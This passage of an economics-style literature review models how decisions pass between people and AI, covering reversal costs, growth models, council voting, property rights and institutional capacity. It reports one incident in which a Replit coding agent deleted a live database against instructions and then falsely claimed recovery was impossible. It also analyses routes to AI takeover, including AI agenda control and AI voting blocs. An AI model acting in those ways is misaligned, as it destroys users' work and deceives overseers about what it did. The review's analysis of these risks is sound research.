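| 100 | 200 | 205 | 170 | 235 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 250 | 147 | 303 |

McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, similarly find that, for plausible values, it is best to delay an investment that can't be undone until its benefits are twice its cost. By that rule, a reversal costing 1,000 would have to be worth 2,000, which again puts the threshold for return at a v of about 300.

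A reversal cost therefore discourages a principal from delegating but, once it has delegated, also discourages it from taking control back. The first effect depends on foresight, because a principal that overlooks the cost delegates as soon as v falls below 200 and discovers only later how expensive it is to return. Competition can also weaken this effect, because a principal that waits pays for human control while its rivals don't. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) considers firms that can test AI at limited cost before committing to it. A pilot that leaves the human staff in place would keep the reversal cost low.

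Reversal costs also give AI suppliers some power over their customers. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, shows that sellers compete hard for new customers because they expect to profit from them later, when leaving is hard. Switching costs include learning a new product, making the transaction, and losing discounts that sellers offer for repeat purchases. In the baseline, a principal with v = 190 gains 10 per period from delegating. Once the principal has delegated, a supplier could raise its price by up to 60 per period before the principal would pay to return to human control. Easy switching between AI suppliers would prevent the price rise, but it wouldn't return decisions to people. Oberman notes that the advisor in his model behaves much like Klemperer's sellers, giving up approval early to gain from the user's reliance later.

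### A model in which control passes both ways

The models in earlier sections mostly follow delegation in one direction. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) instead let a manager move a project back and forth between an autonomous AI agent and a person assisted by AI. The person is more reliable but costs more.

Their reason for switching is that AI errors tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can cause another mistake. In records of 9,017 decisions by AI agents, 270 of which failed, Yan and colleagues found that a model using earlier incidents predicted failures better than one without them. They therefore assume that each incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones, and that human checking weakens this effect. The manager weighs project quality against operating costs, risk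 and a fee for every handover.

Yan and colleagues trained a policy for this manager in a simulation. Higher scores are better, and the scores have no natural unit.

| Policy | Project starts under AI | Project starts under a person |
|---|---|---|
| Control can pass both ways | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| AI throughout | −98.1 | Not applicable |
| Person throughout | Not applicable | −96.0 |

The best amount of human control depends strongly on how errors spread. For projects that start under AI, people are in charge 0.9% of the time when past incidents have half their normal effect on later ones, 46% at the normal level and 74% at one and a half times that level. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its normal level also reduces the human share of time, from 76% to 14% for projects that start under AI and from almost 100% to 19% for projects that start under a person.

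A higher handover fee makes the starting arrangement last longer. It therefore reduces human control in projects that start under AI and increases it in projects that start under a person. The baseline has the same hysteresis.

The policy can return control to people because the simulation makes this easy. The human controller is always available and doesn't lose skill during long periods of AI control, and the manager sees each incident immediately. Real incidents can be harder to assess. In July 2025, according to Yan and colleagues, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Their model also covers a single project whose manager always has the authority to take back control, so it can't show whether a whole society would keep that authority.

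### Can society respond when problems appear?

If people could always take control back, there would be less reason to worry about gradual disempowerment in advance. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, makes this objection. It argues that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup may be too late to stop once it becomes visible, and that powerful opponents would resist any response. A gradual loss of influence gives people time to understand the problem, and they could use AI to help fix it. If everyone were losing influence, everyone would have a strong reason to act. The essay therefore suggests leaving most of the work until the problem starts to appear. It adds that only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, and that cooperation would be easier to sustain because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

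In the comments, researchers who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper reply that losses in different areas can reinforce one another, and that a culture could come to approve of handing over power. Leaders who want to cooperate still have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously right. Some might knowingly accept a deal that keeps them rich and powerful for a century and then leaves their domain to AI. The researchers also point out that wages help people recover from mistakes, since a worker who loses their savings can earn more. A pensioner who loses a pension may have nothing to fall back on.

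It is also unclear who would respond. Chin and colleagues observe that humanity has no central authority or agreed objectives. They warn that a gradual loss of control could weaken people's ability to set goals as well as achieve them. In the baseline model, this would lower v, so the principal might never want to return.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which ordinary institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise, because rebuilding would take so much money for so long that they would choose to spend it on AI instead. The paper doesn't estimate where this threshold lies for any real institution. It also argues that formal channels for objecting to AI decisions can make matters worse, because an institution that appears to listen gains the legitimacy to delegate more.

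The disagreement is partly about how quickly problems are discovered and how quickly the cost of reversal grows. Suppose a visible failure of AI raises v to 300, so returning to human control is worth 100 per period, or 2,000 in total at 5% interest. The reversal cost starts at 1,000 and grows by 10% each period after delegation, so it stays below 2,000 for seven periods. A principal that discovers the problem in period 5 takes the decision back, while one that discovers it in period 10 faces a cost of about 2,600 and leaves the AI in charge. If the cost instead levelled off at 1,900, reversal would be worthwhile whenever the principal discovered the problem. The objection is therefore strongest where problems show up quickly and the cost of reversal stays low. Even then, voters who want to reverse course need political institutions that can act on their wishes.

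A high reversal cost doesn't make the loss permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, because the cost could later fall, for example if AI tutors made it cheaper to train new experts.

Some companies have reversed automation. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for customer service again, after its chief executive acknowledged that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls, but withdrew the cuts within weeks when the staff union challenged them.

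Both companies changed course early, while many people elsewhere still did the same work, and customers or staff could quickly see that something was wrong. A tax office that had relied on AI for twenty years might find no experienced staff to hire and no one who remembered how the work was done before. Public reversals are also a biased sample, because an organisation that wants to take decisions back from AI but can't afford to has no reversal to announce.

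## Substitution between human judgment and AI: Restrepo's growth model

An organisation that has delegated decisions to AI has more reason to take them back if human judgment stays valuable when AI is plentiful. In growth models, which describe how an economy's output and incomes change over decades, that value depends on how easily AI can replace people.

### The elasticity of substitution and the human share

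The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of AI halves relative to the price of human labor. The elasticity is 2 if firms respond by using four times as much AI per person, 1 if they use twice as much, and 0.5 if they use 41% more.

Economists often assume that this number is constant. Output is then

Y = [aH^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

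H is the amount of human judgment, M is the amount of AI, and a is the weight on human judgment. When σ = 1, the formula becomes H^a × M^(1−a).

In a competitive market, a unit of human judgment earns what one more unit would add to output, which is aH^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ). Multiplying by H and dividing by Y gives the human share of income:

aH^ρ / [aH^ρ + (1 − a)M^ρ].

With equal weights, one unit of human judgment and 100 units of AI, the share is 1/(1 + 100^ρ).

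| Elasticity | Human share | Output | Human earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 1.98 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 9% | 30.25 | 2.75 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1% | 50.5 | 0.5 |

With only one unit of AI, the human share is 50% and human earnings are 0.5 in every row. At an elasticity of 2, extra AI cuts the human share to 9% but multiplies human earnings by 5.5. At an elasticity of 0.5, people receive almost all output, but scarce human judgment keeps output below 2 however much AI there is.

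Extra AI never lowers earnings in this formula, but it can lower them when production also needs conventional capital. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers wages if the elasticity is above 1/α, where α is capital's share of income. With a share of one third, the threshold is 3, which is higher than the evidence supports, according to the paper.

### Restrepo's model of an economy that can automate everything

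Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from individual kinds of work instead of assuming an elasticity of substitution between people and AI. He assumes that AI will eventually be able to do each kind of work with some finite amount of computing power, and that the computing power available will grow without limit. He applies the first assumption even to therapy, on the grounds that enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch.

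Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, science, logistics, policing and decision making. Work is supplementary if output can grow forever while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays limited. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples.

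In the model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. If only people did this work, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, so its value would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. Some supplementary work may stay with people permanently, because there are plenty of workers to do it and their wages are too low to justify using compute instead.

An invented example shows what automating the last bottleneck does. Suppose 100 people can each do one unit of either of two tasks, and output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. Without AI, 50 people do each task, output is 50 and each person earns 0.5. AI needs 1 unit of compute to do a unit of the first task. Once it can do the second task, it needs 4 units of compute for each unit. People therefore specialise in the second task.

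| Compute | Output if AI does only the first task | Pay per person | Human share | Output if AI can do both | Pay per person | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 600 | 3 | 50% | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 1,990 | 9.9 | 50% | 10,000 | 1 | 1% |

While only people can do the second task, compute and labour multiply each other, so each person's work becomes more valuable as compute grows. Once AI can do both, output is

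0.25 × (compute + 400).

Labour and compute are now added together instead of multiplied. A person who does one unit of the second task frees 4 units of compute for other work, so their work is worth 4 units of compute, or 1 unit of output, however large the economy becomes. Restrepo proves that this holds for any way of combining tasks with constant returns to scale. Supplementary work that stays with people adds a further fixed amount, and its wages also stay below the cost of the compute that could replace it.

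Labour's share tends to zero because human earnings are fixed while compute keeps growing. This decline could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. If AI needed as many operations as a brain to replace a person, capacity would have to grow between 8 million and 800 million times before labour's share fell to 1%, assuming a population of eight billion. Less growth would be enough if AI could replace a person with fewer operations.

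### Why wages have a floor, and where it lies

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level in an economy without AI. If they did, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to, and add more to output than they had outside it. But a competitive economy already arranges work to maximize output, so no such move can raise it. In the example, people earn 1 each with full automation and 0.5 without AI.

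The floor is the level of pay without AI, and it protects workers as a group, not each occupation. In the example, when AI learns the second task at 3,600 units of compute, pay drops by two-thirds, from 3 to 1, but stays above the floor. Restrepo expects such sudden drops if compute is plentiful and automation is limited by what AI can do. If compute is scarce, total wages rise smoothly throughout the transition.

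In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) stress that today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could end up better off than they would be with no automation but worse off than they are now. They also doubt that compute and labour are the only scarce resources. If production needs rare earth minerals, people in the zone without AI would have to compete for them with the AI economy, and Restrepo's proof fails. Restrepo accepts this but replies that AI would help expand the supply of other resources, and that the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. A rise in that total could nevertheless leave workers who own none of those resources worse off.

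Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), find that wages can collapse before automation is complete. In their model, tasks are complements, and only people can do those not yet automated. Automation at first raises wages, because plentiful capital does more of the work. Later it crowds workers into so few remaining tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. When capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and the elasticity between tasks is 0.2, wages peak at nearly seven times the level without automation, with about 82% of tasks automated. At 91%, they have fallen back to that level. This matches Restrepo's floor, so his reassuring result and their collapse differ partly because he compares final wages with the level without automation, while they compare them with the peak.

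| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining human tasks automated each year | Rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| All tasks automated within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks automated within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then start growing again after about year 9 |

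Wages recover in the last scenario because people save and invest, and as capital accumulates, the remaining human tasks become scarce again. Korinek and Suh show that if some tasks always remain, labour's share can tend to zero, to 100% or to something in between, depending on whether automation or investment is faster. The point at which labour stops being scarce depends on the ratio of capital to labour, not on the elasticity, so a low elasticity doesn't guarantee people a large share.

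Society can also decide to reserve some jobs for people, such as priests, judges and lawmakers, the examples Korinek and Suh mention. In the model, reserving enough jobs can keep wages growing even after full automation becomes technically possible. Judges and lawmakers make decisions for others, so reserving their jobs could protect human control as well as wages.

### When some bottlenecks resist automation

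Restrepo's result changes if people remain essential to even one bottleneck, for instance if only they can check AI's output, as Catalini, Hui and Wu argue. Jones and Tonetti (2026) study an economy full of such "weak links" in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, so very fast work on some tasks can't make up for slow work on others.

If AI did a set of tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

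[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1−σ)),

where s is the share of income those tasks earned before. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so perfecting it would raise output by less than 1%. Perfecting all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. The formula leaves displaced workers out of the remaining tasks, though. If they moved into the other human tasks and did them equally well, the gain from perfecting cognitive work would be about 48%. The assumed elasticity matters even more. At 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple without anyone changing jobs.

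Jones and Tonetti then let automation spread and speed up research, which produces more automation. They calibrate this version to US data, with machines improving either as fast as in private business generally or as fast as in the computer industry. The figures below come from their March 2026 draft.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people at a task, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
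| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its earlier trend in 2060 | Infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Labour's long-run share depends on what happens to the last few tasks that people do. If people must always do 3% of tasks, labour's share tends to 100%. If AI can eventually do every task, labour's share tends to zero. If the fraction of tasks done by people shrinks forever without reaching zero, labour's share settles at about 64%. In the private-business calibration, growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so it would be hard to tell from growth figures which case was coming.

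The calibration relies partly on a rough measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each decade, and its answers put the automated share of tasks in private business at about a third in 1950 and 81% in 2023. When they halve the estimated rate of automation, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

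Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to the weight economists put on weak links. Forecasters also disagree about when automation will arrive. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites 13% growth by 2040 as Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario but expects at least 30%, on the view that automation will come sooner than they assume.

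### What the estimates measure

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite an average of 0.3 from a review of many studies and more recent values between 0.4 and 0.7. But *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which treats the elasticity between AI and labour as the key number in its model, notes that such figures describe traditional capital. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that economy-wide estimates combine too many kinds of capital to be informative about AI.

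Direct estimates for AI are few and inconsistent. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and compute inside AI companies, using 27 yearly observations from four firms. The estimate is 2.58 if research depends on the total amount of compute. It is −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, if research depends on how many experiments a company can run at the size of its largest models. Neither estimate measures how well AI can replace people.

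Other studies measure replacement without estimating an elasticity. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a US expense-management company, to study firms that hired freelancers online. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, the share of firms' spending that went to freelance marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%. Engineer's Codex's *Businesses Are Replacing Freelancers with AI at a 97% Cost Savings* reports that $1 of AI replaced $33 of freelance work among the firms that had spent the most on freelancers. That ratio shows how much cheaper AI was, whereas an elasticity would show how much more AI firms would use if its relative price fell again.

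Evidence on whether AI reduces employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in US occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to other workers, mainly where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. The result holds when they exclude jobs that people can do from home. However, Gan cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the effect of AI on hiring often becomes indistinguishable from zero after accounting for remote work. Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption* reports that, in a sample of more than 21,000 firms, those investing heavily in AI increased their staff by 10% over two years. Firms that already expected to grow may have bought more AI, so the figure doesn't show that AI caused the hiring.

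Even a precise estimate might not last. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found that demand for labour falls in tasks exposed to AI, but that workers can offset part of the loss by moving their effort to other tasks when the exposure is concentrated in a few. Workers can do this only while other tasks remain. Similarly, Gan notes that in jobs that combine producing work with judging it, AI may easily replace people in writing a first draft while making their judgment more valuable. A single estimate for the whole job blends the two effects, so it could come out below 1 and suggest that AI complements people, even though AI is rapidly taking over the drafting.

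In the two-task example, such an estimate could be badly misleading, because the elasticity between compute and people depends on which tasks AI can do. While AI can do only the first task, the elasticity is exactly 1, and the human share stays at 50% at every level of compute in the table. Once AI can also do the second task, the elasticity becomes infinite and the share falls toward zero. Decades of data from before this change would contain no sign of it, so an economist using them would reasonably predict that the share would stay at 50%.

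### Income, ownership and control

A small labour share doesn't imply that people own or decide little. In the richest economy in the example, output is 10,000. The 100 people earn 1 each from work, and the other 9,900 is income from compute. The table describes four ways to run this economy.

| Who owns the compute | Who decides what it does | Labour's share | Typical person's income |
|---|---|---|---|
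| Everyone, in equal parts | A board that everyone elects | 1% | 100 |
| Everyone, in equal parts | An AI manager that nobody can replace | 1% | 100 |
| One person | That person | 1% | 1 |
| One person | An elected parliament, which also taxes half of the compute income and shares it out | 1% | 50.5 |

The labour share is the same in every row. In the first two rows, people also own the same assets and receive the same income, and differ only in whether they can dismiss the manager. In the last row, most people own no compute but still decide how the economy uses it. A growth model that reports wages, output and the labour share can't distinguish between these four societies.

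Restrepo suggests sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource like land and distributing the income from it. Either policy would raise most people's incomes above those in the third row, but wouldn't determine who runs the compute. Both also depend on property rights or tax laws lasting, which his model doesn't examine.

A falling labour share can still weaken people's control indirectly, by making strikes less effective. If all 100 people stopped working in the richest economy, output would fall by 1%. If AI could do only the first task, the same strike would cut output to zero. Restrepo's title refers to this change. Today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped, but in his model output would barely fall. In the weak-link case in which people always do 3% of tasks, they could still halt production by refusing to do them. How much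 that helps people in general depends on how many of them do those tasks and whether they could agree to stop.

Thompson and colleagues also warn that great inequality between workers and the owners of AI could give the owners overwhelming political power. Restrepo's wage floor assumes that workers earn what their work adds to output, but the owners might use their power to change how income is distributed. Workers in the third row could then be worse off than his model predicts. In the fourth row, the parliament would have to stay independent of the one person who owns all the compute.

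## Fixed and changing institutions: RAND's model of collective decisions

An elected parliament can keep an AI-run economy under human control only while people control the parliament. Most delegation models treat votes, laws and ownership as fixed. Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a US policy research organisation, instead model the groups that make decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to track how much power people keep as AI enters these groups.

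### Nine seats and majority rule

A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. On a nine-seat council with majority rule, each of the 126 possible groups of five is a minimal decisive coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The table applies these ideas to an invented council where AI systems take over seats one at a time. The last column assumes that the AI members always vote together and that each person is equally likely to vote either way.

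| AI seats | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI | Chance that the AI members win a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| 1 | 56 | 70 | 0 | 64% |
| 2 | 21 | 105 | 0 | 77% |
| 3 | 6 | 120 | 0 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 0 | 97% |
| 5 | 0 | 125 | 1 | 100% |

A minimal coalition has five members in every row, so its size doesn't distinguish the rows. With four AI seats, people still hold a majority, but they can overrule a united AI bloc only if all five agree. With five AI seats, the AI members can decide everything without any human votes.

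Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. Requiring at least one person in every decisive coalition would still allow four AI seats on this council, and four AIs voting together would win almost every vote. Requiring at least three people would limit AI to two seats.

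The voting rule matters too. If decisions need six votes out of nine, people can no longer decide alone once AI has four seats, but AI can't decide alone until it has six. With four or five AI seats, neither side can change anything without the other. This protects activities that people still run, but if an earlier council delegated a decision to AI, people can't take it back without AI votes.

### Losing influence without losing a vote

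AI members taking seats, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, is one of three ways they expect AI to reduce human agency. Another is disenfranchisement, in which automation leaves fewer people making decisions. If a nine-person board shrinks to three because AI does the rest of its work, the number of minimal coalitions falls from 126 to 3, and two people can decide what used to take five. Every coalition is still human, so a measure based only on their composition would not show the change.

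The third is agenda control, in which AI has no vote but shapes the options people see. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this the most subtle of the three, because people may never learn about the options AI excluded.

Suppose a council of nine people must choose between budgets A, B and C. Three members rank them A-B-C, three B-C-A, and three C-A-B. In votes between two budgets, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by six votes to three. An AI that chooses which two budgets the council votes on can therefore produce any of the three results, even though all nine members are still human and the council still has 126 all-human minimal coalitions.

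Boudreaux suggests detecting such changes by tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each AI handles. But the override rate could also fall because the AI's recommendations have improved.

### When one coalition decides everything

Moon and Boudreaux identify a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. The simplest case is a dictator, human or AI, but a council of nine that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, made up of all nine members. The end state therefore indicates human disempowerment only if AI belongs to that coalition or controls what reaches it.

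Whether a council has reached the end state can also depend on how an analyst counts copies of the same AI. If five independent AI systems hold five seats, the council still has 126 minimal coalitions. If five copies of one model hold those seats and always vote the same way, they amount to one member with five votes, and that member is the only minimal coalition.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not regain control from this state. The AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be complicated and expensive. These are claims about how institutions work, and counting coalitions can't establish them. For example, if voters can replace the whole council with nine people, an AI majority is reversible whatever the coalition count.

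### What decides who gets a seat

Boudreaux describes making small changes to a decision-making group and observing how its coalitions shift. The changes to the group come from outside the model, so it can show what happens when an AI gains a seat in the group, but not why anyone would give it one.

In a simple extension of the model, the council itself changes the number of AI seats. Suppose it votes each year on whether AI should have one more seat or one fewer. Each human member votes for more with a probability of 40%, and AI members always vote for more.

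| AI seats | Chance that AI gains another seat |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 100% |

The council is more likely to remove AI than to expand it when AI holds one seat, but more likely to expand it when AI holds two, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Starting from an all-human council, AI reaches a majority after about 24 years on average, and people can't vote it out after that.

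If nine people outside the council make the yearly decision instead, each with the same 40% probability of voting for another AI seat, the chance of adding one stays at 27%. An AI majority takes more than 500 years on average, and the outsiders can still remove it. Human opinion is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from whether council members can change the council's membership.

### Voting rights as the result of a bargain

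A model with endogenous institutions also needs to explain why powerful people would share power. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that elites in nineteenth-century Europe extended the vote to prevent revolution. Higher benefits alone might not have been enough, because elites could withdraw them once the danger passed. The vote made future redistribution credible by giving poorer citizens power over later governments.

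A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an elite can transfer at most 40 per period to the other citizens, who value income in the next period at 90% of income now. Citizens can organise a revolt in only a fraction q of periods, and the elite pays only in those periods because it has no reason to pay in the others. From the start of a crisis, such payments are worth as much to citizens as a steady income of

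40 × (0.1 + 0.9q).

If revolt is possible in 10% of periods, this is 7.6. The vote is worth more because citizens can use it to collect 40 in every period. The elite chooses whichever offer leaves it with the most while still making revolt unattractive.

| Value of revolt to citizens, per period | Revolt possible in 10% of periods | Revolt possible in 80% of periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No concession | No concession |
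| 5 | Temporary payments | Temporary payments |
| 30 | The vote | Temporary payments |
| 50 | Neither is enough | Neither is enough |

A more frequent threat of revolt can make the elite less likely to extend the vote. When citizens can revolt in 80% of periods, they can rely on regular payments even without the vote.

AI could weaken citizens' bargaining position by reducing the need for workers who might strike and soldiers who might refuse orders. If the value of revolt fell from 30 to 5 before citizens had the vote, the elite would offer temporary payments instead of extending it. If the value fell afterwards, the result would depend on whether the elite could withdraw the vote. In their 2000 model, Acemoglu and Robinson assume it can't, which makes the promise credible. In later work, they allow elites to take power back through coups.

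Suppose the elite can cancel elections during a quiet period. At a revolt value of 5, its future payments after cancelling would have a present value of about 24, while it would lose 400 if elections continued. Elections therefore survive only if cancelling them causes the elite other losses of more than about 376. Part of those losses comes from judges, officials and soldiers who would refuse to cooperate. AI that replaces them would make revolt less effective and reduce what the elite loses by cancelling elections.

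Citizens could use their votes to strengthen constitutional protections before their bargaining power falls. Voting rights may also depend less on threats than this model assumes. Parties sometimes extend the vote to gain supporters, and many people support equal rights on principle.

### Who keeps bargaining power

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) distinguishes workers whose bargaining power AI might reduce from those who might keep theirs. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when "networkers" could work from home while "caretakers" had to be present to look after people and places. Networkers receive digital information, apply their knowledge to it and send out new information, so in principle AI could learn to do any of their jobs.

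Myerson contrasts this with the nineteenth century, when motors replaced human muscle and electrical communication made human thinking more useful. These technologies led to a large, literate middle class working in big organisations, which may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheaper, so that fewer people direct larger organisations. Myerson fears that this concentration of control could undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations. He also suggests taxing AI to subsidise human education, because people have less reason to invest in skills if employers pay less for them.

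Moon and Boudreaux's measures can illustrate why local institutions might matter. If nine towns each have a nine-seat council, a group needs 25 seats to control five of the towns, but it would need only five seats if a single nine-seat council governed all nine. Local government offers little protection, though, if every town uses the same AI to prepare its decisions or if the national government can overrule all the towns.

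AI could also strengthen citizens. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a future in which people use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, which currently takes time and expertise. In Page's bad scenario, governments use AI to watch for dissent. In the bargaining model, easier fact-checking could help citizens notice a broken promise and organise against it, while surveillance would reduce the value of revolt. Including only one of these effects in the model would largely determine the direction of the result.

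### Whether property rights would last

Owners could keep some influence after their work loses its value if property rights last. Douglas objects to models that assume they will, and expects that property rights would not preserve human influence by default.

The best argument that property rights will last is that many owners depend on the same rules. Children, pensioners and absent shareholders keep their property even though they do no work for the companies they own. AI-run firms would also need secure ownership to borrow, invest and trade with one another. If a government seized human-owned assets, other owners might fear that theirs would be next.

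Suppose people's assets earn 20 per period, and seizing them would frighten other owners into investing less, which would cost the government 30 per period. The government would then lose money by seizing them, even if people had no other bargaining power. But if it could convince AI-run firms that it would only seize human property, the cost might fall to 10, and seizure would be profitable. Human property is therefore safest when the same laws protect all assets and a government can't easily separate human-owned assets from the rest.

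Existing law may also be able to keep autonomous AI under human ownership. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines an automated newsletter that keeps publishing and collecting payments after the record of its owner is lost. The economist Tyler Cowen suggests that nobody would own AI agents that other agents create without human instructions. Fagan argues that established property rules can assign them an owner. Under the principle of accession, the law can give a traceable agent to the person whose property produced it. If the agent is untraceable, the law can give it to the first person who gains access and takes custody.

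AI agents without known owners could also reduce tax revenue. An automated tax-filing service with no known owner might pay no tax, undercut its taxed competitors and gradually replace them. Fagan proposes paying a bounty when taking custody of an AI costs more than the AI is worth. If it costs 100 to take control of an agent worth 60, any bounty above 40 makes the effort worthwhile.

However, Fagan expects that ownership may become "increasingly provisional", with the law reassigning AI to whoever can use it efficiently. The law could then ensure that every AI has an owner without guaranteeing that today's owners keep theirs. Even secure ownership may leave people with income but little control, as in the growth-model example where everyone owned computing power but nobody could replace the AI manager.

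### Institutions that lose the ability to object

People may also keep their rights but lose the ability to use them. Subramanyam Sahoo models this loss in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*. In the model, AI systems that compete for attention push governments towards visible emergencies. Governments then neglect slower problems, lose the experts who understood them, and delegate more decisions to AI.

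The model measures an institution's capacity, C, to challenge and change AI recommendations. Each year, capacity becomes

C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates and δ is the loss caused by delegation. The loss from disuse, α, applies only in years when people don't use their capacity. Delegation rises when emergencies attract more attention and when human capacity falls. Sahoo bases the loss rates on studies of outsourcing, organisational learning and fading skills.

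| Loss from delegation, δ | Loss from disuse, α | Time until recovery becomes impractical |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 years |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 years |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 years |

Sahoo concludes that the loss rates affect the timing but not the endpoint. This follows from the equation's assumption that lost capacity is never recovered. Capacity can stay constant only if the institution delegates nothing and uses its capacity every year. Any lasting loss rate above zero eventually pushes capacity below any threshold.

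Adding recovery changes the endpoint. Suppose that training and new hiring restore a fraction g of the missing capacity each year. With full delegation and no use, capacity settles at

g / (g + 0.17)

under the middle set of loss rates. If g is 5%, that is 23% of full capacity, and if g is 17%, it is 50%. With a threshold of 10%, an annual recovery rate of only 2% would be just enough to stay above it. Whether the institution passes the point of no return therefore depends on a recovery rate that Sahoo's equation leaves out.

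Sahoo also tests remedies. Formal channels for challenging AI decisions delay the threshold from about 18 years to 25, and protected budgets for long-term work delay it to 38. A package that adds mandatory human deliberation, public forums on values and barriers between economic and political power leads to recovery. The published equation can't produce that recovery without a further assumption.

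The historical evidence is weak. According to Sahoo, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered after the financial crisis. Lower spending doesn't by itself show that institutions lost the ability to make decisions. The paper also gives the $92 billion as about 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right because total spending in 2024 was more than $6 trillion.

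An objection to the model's timing is that human and institutional capacity may have declined before AI became widespread. In PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, the share of US adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is at most an indirect measure of how well institutions work. But if other causes are already reducing capacity, limiting delegation to AI won't be enough to restore it.

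In Sahoo's equation, starting with less capacity only modestly shortens the time to reach the threshold. With full delegation and the middle loss rates, capacity falls to a 10% threshold in about 12 years if it starts at 100% and about 10 years if it starts at 60%. The starting point would matter more in a model where strong institutions recover and weak ones don't.

### Institutions that restrict delegation

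Institutions can also respond to problems by limiting AI. *When Task Structure Is Ignored* models this response inside firms under pressure to adopt AI quickly. A firm divides its resources between making delegation easier and understanding its tasks well enough to delegate them safely. If delegation grows too quickly, hidden risks build up until the firm imposes restrictions, usually after a delay.

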